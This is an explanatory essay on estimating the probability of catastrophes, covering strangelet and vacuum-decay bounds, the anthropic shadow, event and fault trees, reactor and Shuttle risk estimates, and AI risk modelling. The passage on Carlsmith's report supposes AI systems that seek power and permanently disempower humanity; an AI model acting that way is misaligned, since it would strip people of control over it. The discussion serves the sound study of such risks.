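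Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely. Strangelets would be cold and fragile, and the collisions are so hot that other physicists had compared making one to making an ice cube in a furnace. One estimate, from a model fitted to data from an older accelerator, was that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. But nobody can calculate the properties of strange matter exactly from the theory of quarks, so both groups looked for evidence that depended less on theory and found it in cosmic rays.

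### What the Moon and the stars show

Cosmic rays are particles, including heavy nuclei, that travel through space at close to the speed of light. Some carry at least as much energy as RHIC's beams. Because the Moon has no atmosphere, they strike its iron-rich surface directly. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁸ iron nuclei had hit other iron nuclei there in five billion years with at least the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator. A dangerous strangelet that came to rest on the Moon would have converted all of it into strange matter.

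A strangelet would be less likely to survive on the Moon than at RHIC. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so some of the products may be almost at rest. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one and the products fly onward, so a strangelet would probably break up before it stopped. To allow for this, the committee assumed that a strangelet's chance of surviving on the Moon was only a millionth of its chance at RHIC, which cut 10²⁸ collisions to 10²² effective trials. If the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet were one in 10²² per RHIC collision, the Moon should have produced about one by now. Multiplying that chance by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a ceiling of 2 in 100 billion on the chance of producing one during the ten-year run.

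The committee repeated the calculation with stricter criteria for which collisions resemble RHIC's. In the table, "gold" includes every nucleus with more than 70 protons.

| Collisions counted as similar | Effective trials on the Moon | Ceiling for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
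| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | No useful ceiling |

The ceiling is 500,000 times higher in the third row than in the first, although both rows rely on the same evidence, the Moon's survival. Jaffe and colleagues took the first row very seriously because they believed that lower energies favour strangelets and that iron is a reasonable substitute for gold. Someone who insists on the closest match to RHIC learns nothing from the Moon, because too few gold nuclei have hit it at that energy.

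Dar and colleagues worried about a different mismatch. If collisions made strangelets only at rest relative to the colliding pair, every strangelet made on the Moon would have started out at nearly the speed of light, and almost none would have survived. Nobody expected strangelets to form only this way, but Dar and colleagues wanted an upper limit on the risk that held even in the worst case. They therefore used natural head-on collisions, which occasionally happen in deep space when two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy meet.

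Collisions between heavy cosmic rays in space are rare, but space is large and the galaxy is about ten billion years old, so many have happened. Any slow strangelet they produced would drift with the surrounding gas until the gas collapsed into a star. The gas that forms a star like the Sun initially fills about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres. From the number of heavy cosmic rays, Dar and colleagues calculated that if each collision makes a slow strangelet with probability *p*, the chance that a star contains one is about 10¹⁶ × *p*. The strangelet would consume the star and release enough energy to look like a supernova. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae per thousand years. Astronomers would surely have noticed if a new kind of explosion had raised that number by half, so *p* must be below about 10⁻¹⁹. The chance that RHIC would make such a strangelet in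 its ten years of operation is therefore below about 2 in 100 million.

Stars do explode, so this isn't strictly a zero-event argument. The ceiling comes from how many strangelet explosions could go unnoticed among the ordinary ones. Dar and colleagues also considered a strangelet that takes a very long time to consume the Earth, and their most pessimistic assumptions raised the ceiling to 2 in a million.

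The same stars provide much weaker evidence about the safety of a more powerful machine. Heavy-ion collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction near Geneva, would have a beam energy 30 times higher, and far fewer cosmic rays reach that energy. Dar and colleagues found that this made the safety margin about 50,000 times smaller. With a similar number of collisions, the upper limit on the risk over ten years would be roughly one in a thousand. They advised finding better limits before relying on the argument for that collider.

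### Kent's objections

Dar and colleagues concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". They calculated how long the collider would take, on average, to produce one dangerous strangelet if the risk were at their ceiling of 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, that takes 500 million years. But at that level of risk, a run of that length would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Kent pointed out that the result was consistent with a high probability of disaster at some point during the run. It showed only that disaster was unlikely very early on.

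The Brookhaven committee had made a similar mistake. In the first version of its report, two of the risk ceilings based on the Moon's survival were about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000, which the committee said left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent replied that no sane person would offer the public a 1-in-10,000 ceiling on the destruction of the Earth as a comfortable margin. The committee then removed the reassuring descriptions and refined its calculations, which lowered the ceilings tenfold. It also said it would not try to decide how large a risk was acceptable. According to Kent, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version as late as April 2003.

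In a note he added in 2015, Kent guessed at how the physicists had gone wrong. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The chance of the Moon surviving that many is *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a decimal point followed by more than 4,000 zeros. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe, but not a much less likely one, however reassuring that figure looks. If RHIC's chance of destroying the Earth were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would fall to one. The Moon would then have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival can't rule out a risk of that size.

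The published upper limits based on the Moon's survival all correspond to one expected strangelet. The rule of three uses three instead, because the chance of seeing none when three are expected is *e*⁻³, or about 5%. Tripling the published limits therefore gives the usual 95% confidence and raises the highest to 3 in 100,000. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about which collisions count.

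These figures are all ceilings, not estimates, and Kent noted that the true risk would be exactly zero if current theory was right. He thought people should judge a ceiling by asking whether they would still go ahead if they knew the risk was that high. If they would not, the ceiling can't justify the experiment without other arguments. In his view, Dar and colleagues' figure failed this test once he multiplied it by the number of people alive. The test is severe, but it is fair when a committee claims that its ceiling is enough on its own. A committee that also has good theoretical reasons to expect no strangelets can fairly combine them with the ceiling. Kent warned, however, that the theory and the ceilings are not independent, because physicists used some of the same theory to calculate the ceilings.

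In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and looked for ways strangelets could be dangerous at RHIC without having destroyed the Moon or any stars. If only collisions between two gold-like nuclei can make strangelets in significant numbers, the Moon's survival puts no upper limit on the risk. If strangelets last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, they could start a runaway reaction on Earth, but those in deep space would decay before a star formed around them. Strangelets in space also meet mostly hydrogen, and absorbing it might make them harmless even if absorbing heavier nuclei would not.

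Kent also described a way that positive strangelets, which both groups had called harmless, might be dangerous. Inside the Sun, gravity would press nuclei against a positive strangelet despite the electrical repulsion, and the runaway reaction might begin there. A strangelet made at Brookhaven would have to be carried to the Sun, but spacecraft sometimes contain reused parts from particle detectors. The Moon's survival is no evidence about this danger, because a positive strangelet would not have harmed the Moon. The supernova argument does apply, with the same weaknesses as before.

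Jaffe and colleagues accepted in their revision that no upper limit on the risk based only on observation would hold under every worst-case assumption. They replied that an assumption that makes the evidence inapplicable doesn't make dangerous strangelets more likely, and that their confidence had always rested mainly on theory. The Moon and supernova arguments also partly fill each other's gaps. The supernova argument doesn't rule out short-lived strangelets, but those would still have destroyed the Moon. The Moon argument doesn't rule out strangelets that form only at rest or only from gold, but the supernova argument does. Strangelets would need two unrelated properties to fall outside both arguments, so the two together are stronger than either alone, though nobody quantified by how much.

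### When nobody would be left to notice

The committee calculated a far lower ceiling on the probability of another possible disaster, vacuum decay. Some physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its most stable state and that a violent enough collision could tip it into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated how many cosmic-ray collisions had taken place in the region from which light has had time to reach the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues updated the estimate to about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy. None of them had caused vacuum decay, so the committee divided RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number and got a ceiling of 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

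But if one of those collisions had caused vacuum decay, nobody would be here to count them. This distortion, called an observation selection effect, arises because only survivors can look back at the record. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) illustrates the problem with an extreme case. If vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, almost every planet would be lost, but any people who existed would still live on one that had escaped so far, and would look back on billions of years without a catastrophe.

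For most cosmic disasters, Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed the observers. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers have also seen planets around other stars block part of their star's light, which a collapsed planet would be too small to do. Many stars are more than ten billion years old. The supernova evidence has the same advantage, because a distant star's explosion doesn't kill the astronomers who observe it. The Moon's survival is weaker evidence, because a Moon that turned into strange matter might have scattered strangelets over the Earth.

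This approach does not work for vacuum decay. Its effects would arrive at the same moment as the light that could have warned of it, so nobody can see it happen elsewhere. For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, very few regions of space would last long enough to form a planet so late, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier.

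The calculation starts with an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time *t*, and multiplies that number by *e*⁻ᵗᐟᵀ, the chance that a region survives until then if disasters come once every *T* years on average. When *T* is one billion years, a region is about 55 times less likely to last 9.1 billion years than 5.1 billion. Observers also need time to evolve after their planet forms, but the length of that delay doesn't affect the result, because it lowers the chances of early and late planets in the same proportion. If disasters came more often than once in 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the disaster rate is once in 2.5 billion years.

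To apply this to accelerators, Tegmark and Bostrom needed to know how much more often nature produces dangerous collisions than accelerators do. They used a deliberately low factor of 1,000 from the Brookhaven report. Dividing one disaster per billion years by 1,000 gives an upper limit on the risk from accelerators of one in a trillion per year. This figure depends on treating the Earth as a typical inhabited planet, and on a model of planet formation that they thought could shift their results by about 20%. It depends much more on natural collisions being equivalent to those in the accelerator, the assumption that caused the trouble over strangelets.

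That assumption is also why the result does not cover dangers that technology creates. Tegmark and Bostrom limited it to catastrophes whose frequency does not depend on human activity, and they listed nuclear war, engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology as dangers it leaves out. It covers particle accelerators only because cosmic rays were colliding long before anyone built one. Nobody was designing viruses during the first nine billion years of the universe, so the Earth's age is no evidence about the danger from designed viruses. For such a technology, the trials begin when people first use it. Fifty years without a catastrophe, treated as fifty trials, give an upper limit of 6% a year on the risk, and even that assumes later versions are no more dangerous than the first.

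### Does survival hide past danger?

If observers can live only on planets where disasters haven't wiped them out, the Earth's geological record may make natural disasters look rarer than they are. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named this effect and gave a simple model of it. Suppose that in a given million years a planet has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and that its early humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 have an eruption, and humans survive on 50 of them. Humans also live on the 500 planets without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or 9%, would find an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50%. Survivors who took 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

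The factor grows without limit as survival becomes less likely. For an event that would certainly have killed everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record deserves no confidence, and they criticise Hut and Rees's argument on these grounds. They also point out that no geologist could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth within the last million years, because no humans would be alive after such an impact. The absence of such a crater therefore can't show that asteroids of this size are rare.

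They expect the bias to affect estimates of hazards that could have wiped out humans or their ancestors and whose frequency people know mainly from traces on Earth, such as asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and extreme solar flares. People can avoid it by counting causes instead of past effects. For example, astronomers now estimate the asteroid danger mainly by finding asteroids with telescopes, and an asteroid is visible whether or not an earlier one killed anybody. The Moon's craters provide another record of impacts and last much longer than the Earth's, but scientists can't yet date enough of them, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago.

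Critics dispute whether there is any bias to correct. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that nobody could discover a past catastrophe that had permanently wiped out life, but denies that this distorts estimates from the historical record the way survivorship bias distorts other samples. An online post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also argues against the correction but calls its conclusion extremely uncertain.

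Suppose people in the volcano model don't know whether the chance of an eruption is 50% or 10%, and they find no eruption in their past. One way to weigh this evidence is to ask how likely they were to be alive with a clean record. That probability is 50% if the risk is high and 90% if it is low, so the record favours the low risk by 1.8 to 1. The chance of surviving an eruption makes no difference, because people with a clean record had no eruption to survive. People who reason this way can use the record exactly as they would for a harmless event.

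The other way is to consider only the populations that survived and calculate what share of them have a clean record. That share is 500 out of 550 (91%) when the risk is high and 900 out of 910 (99%) when it is low. A clean record then favours the low risk by only 1.09 to 1, and it would favour neither if eruptions always killed everyone. The anthropic shadow appears only in this second calculation.

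Russian roulette makes the first calculation look right. Suppose a man has a revolver that is either empty or has one bullet in its six chambers, and he spins the cylinder before each shot. After surviving 20 shots, he should be fairly sure that it is empty, because a loaded one would have killed him 97% of the time. His survival is good evidence even though he could never have observed his own death. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that this man existed before the first shot, whereas nobody singled out the Earth before there was life on it. In a universe with enough planets, some will escape disaster however high the risk is, and those are the ones with people on them. The right calculation for the Earth then depends on whether people should reason as inhabitants of this particular planet or as observers who could have found themselves on any inhabited one, which philosophers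 have not settled.

The disagreement matters less for recent dangers. People alive in the 1950s could have asked whether a nuclear war would kill them, just as the man could ask about the revolver, so the years since then are ordinary evidence, though the record is short. Tegmark and Bostrom's ceiling is also valid on either view. They took survival as given, so if survival is itself evidence of safety, their ceiling is higher than it needed to be.

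Anyone who accepts the anthropic shadow may also have to reconsider the risks of human activity. *A Pin and a Balloon* estimates in its abstract that survivorship bias would shorten the expected future of life on Earth by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which still leaves millions of years. But it also suggests that people are more likely to live in a world where a sterilising catastrophe is overdue and a small disturbance could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. Its example is runaway global warming. A critic of the shadow has no reason to think such a catastrophe is overdue, but would still have to check whether the disturbance is new, because a long period of survival without it does not show what it would do.

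## Estimating probability from scenarios and precursors

When a technology is new, people can learn little from a clean record, but they may know a good deal about its parts. In the early 1970s no large water-cooled power reactor in the United States had melted its core, yet engineers had seen thousands of valves stick and pumps fail to start. Risk analysts used that knowledge to estimate the chance of a meltdown. They split the accident into steps, gave each step a probability and combined the probabilities. Later they also used precursors, which are near misses in which some of the steps happened but not all.

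### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from something going wrong and works forward. At each branch a safeguard either works or fails, and the analyst gives each outcome a probability given everything earlier on the path. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path, and adding up the chances of all the paths that end in disaster gives the total chance of disaster in that tree. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the failures that could cause it. It joins failures with an AND if all of them must occur and with an OR if any one is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both trees to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

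Suppose a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. Either of two emergency pumps could then cool the core alone, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so a broken pipe leads to a meltdown once in 10 million years. But suppose both pumps draw on one power supply, which is dead one time in 1,000. The chance of losing both pumps rises to about 11 in 10,000, which makes a meltdown from a broken pipe about 11 times as likely. An analyst who overlooked the shared supply would underestimate the risk by that factor, even with the right figures for the pipe and each pump.

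A second path might begin with operators turning off the cooling by mistake and end in a melted core once in a million years. Adding this to the first path's 1.1 in a million gives 2.1 in a million. The sum is exact only if the two paths can't both happen, but the error is tiny when the probabilities are this small.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report estimates the probability that certain AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people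 would affect those plans. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
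| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the numbers unstable. When he put in low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% but left the six published figures unchanged. Going from 5% to 10% roughly doubles the odds, so one piece of evidence twice as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one would justify it. In November 2025 he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That claim has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to the six steps, so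 it estimates a different quantity from the earlier two totals.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use such figures, since governments have to set priorities and don't spend much effort on the risk of alien invasion. A range from 1% to 40% gives a government little help in setting a budget, but the breakdown into steps is still useful. Two people who arrive at 1% and 40% can compare their tables, find that they disagree mostly about the third step, and argue about that.

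### When multiplying misleads

Carlsmith listed several ways that splitting an event into a chain of steps can bias the estimate of its probability. One is that people hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so each added step tends to lower the final estimate even if it isn't a real obstacle. If six steps are each 99% likely, all six will happen 94% of the time. Someone too cautious to go above 80% for any of them would get at most 26%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

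When people estimate the chance of a later step, they also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver later accepted that his reasoning had been wrong, although one upset doesn't refute a 2% forecast, and titotal thinks he probably ignored the connections between stages. A candidate who gets through the first four has turned out to be stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fifth should go up. Carlsmith tried to allow for this. His 40% estimate for the step after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage took into account his view that such a world would be in dire trouble.

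There is some evidence that people give a lower probability when they estimate it in steps. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, includes a survey of 42 people interested in the subject. Assuming that someone builds human-level AI, they estimated the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument, and also estimated the total directly. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, whereas multiplying the average figures for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the gap was wider, at 39.1% against 29.6%. It isn't clear which figure to trust. People who estimate the total directly may forget some of the obstacles, which listing the steps is meant to prevent.

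Listing steps can also push an estimate up. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests that Carlsmith's breakdown may bias readers towards low figures because it is framed around avoiding a catastrophe. Eli would rather ask about achieving a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching safety takes six achievements and each is 80% likely, the chance of safety is 26% and the chance of failure is 74%. A cautious guesser who puts every step at 80% can therefore make disaster look unlikely by listing steps towards disaster, or likely by listing steps towards safety. Carlsmith recalculated his own estimate with three steps instead of six, and again with steps towards a good outcome, and got about 5% each time. But he had chosen the numbers to be consistent with each other, so their agreement is only a weak check.

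The other main criticism is that a single path leaves out every other way of reaching the same end. Suppose there are five independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance. The chance of escaping all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of catastrophe is 41%. Even an accurate estimate of one route would understate the total risk by about a factor of four. Carlsmith acknowledged that his product was a lower limit for this reason. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of his three properties might still seek power. He thought such cases would add a percentage point or two. He left out other kinds of AI catastrophe, including people using obedient systems to do harm.

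The figure of 41% depends on the routes being independent. If all five share a weak point, so that they are either all open or all closed, the total is still 10%. A pessimist can also inflate the total by describing one route in five ways and counting each description. A route should count separately only if it would stay open when the others were closed.

### The mean, the median and what each is for

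The probabilities in a tree are themselves uncertain. Suppose a disaster needs two independent steps, and an analyst thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 100%. That gives four equally likely cases. The risk is 0.01% if both steps are at 1%, 1% in the two cases with one step at each value, and 100% if both are at 100%. The median risk is 1%, but the mean is 25.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which disaster is certain.

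*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applied this to AI, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed for estimating how likely it is that other civilisations exist in the universe. A computer picked one survey answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs, and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Low results are common because one low step is enough to produce them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding another step cannot raise that product, because no probability can exceed 100%.

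The essay's headline estimate is 1.6%, far below the 18.7% that came from multiplying the average answers. The 1.6% is a geometric mean, an average based on multiplying instead of adding, which a few very small values can lower sharply. Readers who replied objected to using it as a probability. One gave the example of a gamble whose chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance of winning is the ordinary mean, 25%, but the essay's method, which takes the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 9%. If winning pays $80 and losing costs $20, the gamble is worth $5 on average, yet someone who believed the 9% figure would turn it down.

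The same reader put the ordinary mean of the essay's simulated risks at 9.65%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. If the simulation had drawn the survey answers independently, the mean should have been about 18.7%, the product of the mean answers for each step. The simulation must therefore have treated the answers in some other way, but both means are much higher than the headline figure. Independent draws may also be the wrong model, because a single fact, such as how hard AI systems are to control, could make several steps likely or unlikely together. Independent draws ignore this and combine one person's optimism about a step with another's pessimism about the next. In the two-step example, the mean rises from 25.5% to 50% if the steps are always both at 1% or both at 100%.

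When a decision cannot be postponed, the mean is the right figure to use because the expected loss depends on it. A precaution that would remove the danger at a cost of 5% of what is at stake is worth taking if the risk is 25.5%, but not if it is 1%. The median is useful for judging whether the risk is more likely to be above or below a given size. The essay's optimistic conclusion, that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, is a judgment of this kind. It could be true even if the mean risk, which should guide the decision, is several times higher.

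The spread of possible values matters when people can still find out more. In the two-step example with independent steps, learning that the first step has a probability of 1% would cut the overall risk from 25.5% to about 0.5%, and learning that it is certain would raise the risk to 50.5%, so an inquiry that could settle which is true would be very valuable. The essay applies this to AI and recommends spending more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. In its simulations, the most informative of Carlsmith's steps was whether people could contain a misbehaving system before it disempowered nearly everyone.

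### How the reactor and Shuttle estimates turned out

Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the Reactor Safety Study, which examined two American plants in detail. His team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year of operation, and thought it might be as high as about 1 in 3,000. In 1978 a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but found that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. The panel couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

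By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2.5%; at 1 in 3,000, it was about 15%. The accident was therefore evidence against the central estimate but did not refute it. The United States has now passed about 5,000 reactor-years without a second core melt at a commercial plant. A rate of 1 in 5,000 is four times Rasmussen's central estimate but still within his range. The accident also fit his team's earlier finding that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks that had worried regulators. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling.

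The study did worse on causes that disable several safeguards together. In March 1975, a few months before the final version came out, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled many of the emergency cooling systems at once. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup power at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted. Rasmussen's team had judged that floods and earthquakes added little to the risk. Worldwide, five large power reactors have melted in three accidents over about 20,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, we would expect one. This comparison is rough, since Rasmussen studied American designs and the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was very different. But the tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns, and an analyst who treated those reactors as independent would have thought their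 joint failure almost impossible.

The Space Shuttle gives a cleaner test because two groups at NASA gave very different estimates of the risk. The physicist Richard Feynman was a member of the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger. He wrote in an appendix to its report that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. He noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

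The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights ended in the loss of the vehicle and everyone aboard. If the risk of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least two losses was 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was slightly less than one in a million. Exactly two losses in 135 flights multiplies the odds in favour of the engineers' figure over the managers' by about 260,000. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight had already multiplied them by nearly 800.

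The managers had not used a tree to reach their figure. Feynman quoted a NASA document's argument that the chance of success had to be very close to 1 because the vehicle carried people, and he asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The higher estimates were supported by data from past flights. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25, and thought that better parts and inspection might reduce this to 1 in 100. Even that may have been optimistic for the early flights. When NASA reanalysed the programme near its end, it put the risk at about 1 in 10 for the first flight and about 1 in 90 for the last.

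### Extrapolating from smaller events

Analysts don't need a tree for some disasters because they are larger versions of something that happens often. Small asteroids hit the atmosphere every year, and astronomers can count the larger ones with telescopes before they hit. An asteroid a kilometre across strikes the Earth about once in half a million years, and one ten kilometres across about once in 100 million. Nobody has seen either happen, but the estimates are good because large and small asteroids move under the same gravity, and the number of asteroids falls in a regular way as size increases. Asteroids also don't change their behaviour in response to what people do. Even here, as titotal points out, the chance of an impact is only part of the chance of extinction. The rest depends on whether people could deflect the asteroid or survive the blast, and there is no record of that.

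Titotal applied the same method to a human danger, terrorism. Researchers had collected data on more than 13,000 attacks over about 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Titotal extended the line from the worst known attacks to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, then advised readers not to take the number seriously. The data covered three powers of ten, and the extension covered seven more. If each tenfold increase makes attacks 30 times rarer instead of ten times rarer, the estimate is off by a factor of more than 2,000 after seven increases. The slope of the power law had also changed a good deal during the 50 years of data.

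Extrapolation is harder for most technological risks because a small industrial accident and a large one may work by different mechanisms, as with uranium below and above critical mass. The technology also changes while people are collecting the data. AI has caused too few deaths so far to show a trend, and titotal thinks a line fitted to them would probably give a very low chance of extinction. That estimate would be based on the systems that caused those deaths, but the worry is about much more capable ones.

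In the biologist's case, records of laboratory infections can help an analyst estimate the first step of the tree, how often an engineered germ would escape, since the doors, gloves and tired workers will be much the same as for a known germ. The second step is how far the germ would spread, and the analyst needs biological theory to estimate that because no such organism has existed before.

### Risk models for AI, and the scenarios nobody lists

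Since 2025 several groups have tried to apply the methods of reactor engineers to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into building scenarios, which trace the causes that lead from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. Touzet and colleagues found that AI developers mostly do neither in full. The scores that companies publish for what their models can do are only one input to a risk estimate, though people read them as measures of danger. To turn a high score on a test of biology knowledge into a risk, an analyst would also have to estimate how many people want to misuse that knowledge, what else they would need, and who might stop them. Touzet and colleagues also complain that published estimates tend to ignore how one step depends on another, which is the same mistake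 as overlooking the pumps' shared power supply.

European Union guidance for developers of the most powerful models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concluded that there is no agreed best method. They compare two leading proposals. The first builds detailed scenarios and estimates the probability of each. The second uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which events depend on which, so that news about one event changes the probabilities of the others. These networks can represent a shared cause directly, but they need many input numbers, and for AI most of those have to come from expert judgement.

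Reactor engineers had the advantage of being able to list nearly everything that might break. Jackson and colleagues think classical methods fit AI poorly because a general-purpose system works in open-ended surroundings, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and its errors may not look like errors. In one adaptation they describe, assessors work through a fixed list of a system's abilities and the areas of life it could affect, so that they don't analyse only the scenarios people already talk about. This produces broad bands of risk and a record of the assumptions behind them, which seems more honest than giving a figure like 5.1%.

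No list of scenarios is complete, however, and a tree gives a probability of zero to anything it leaves out. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes that one team write detailed accounts of imagined disasters and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs, in repeated rounds. American insurers already do something similar. Under a federal terrorism insurance programme, the government has asked them to estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive bomb in Atlanta.

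Carpenter and colleagues conclude from a mathematical model that the two teams should work independently. They expect the process to calm some fears and raise others, since a vague dread can shrink once somebody has to write out how the catastrophe would happen and an underwriter has to price it. In the model, the procedure also does better than relying on past events alone, given reasonable assumptions about the cost of inventing and assessing scenarios. But it can't measure how much the list leaves out. A rough check is to count how many past accidents had been on somebody's list. If a third had not, the total probability from the listed scenarios should be raised by about half. Reactors have had three major accidents that could be checked this way, but there have been no AI catastrophes to check, so the allowance for unlisted AI scenarios is a guess. A longer list also wouldn't remove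 the chance that the whole model is wrong.

### How much a precursor should change an estimate

Nuclear analysts measure a near miss by estimating how likely it was to end in a core melt. Suppose a pipe breaks and one of two pumps fails to start, so that only the second pump protects the core. If that pump had a 1% chance of failing, the analyst counts the incident as one hundredth of a core melt. In 1982 researchers at Oak Ridge added up such fractions for American reactors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated that severe core damage occurred about once in every 200 to 600 years of reactor operation. That rate is at least 30 times Rasmussen's central figure.

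The nuclear industry said this estimate was far too high. At those rates, the United States should have had between 8 and 23 more damaged cores in the four and a half decades since, but it has had none. Either the method exaggerated how close the incidents came to core damage, or operators fixed the problems the incidents revealed. Regulators demanded many changes after Three Mile Island, so the fixes must explain part of the difference, but we can't tell from the record how much.

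People can also read a near miss as reassurance. On several flights before Challenger, hot gas had eaten into the rubber seals of the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the depth at which they would fail. Managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the engineers had not designed the seals to erode, so the erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening. The seals' survival would have been good evidence of safety if the engineers had known why the damage stopped where it did, but they didn't, so it was evidence of little more than luck on those flights.

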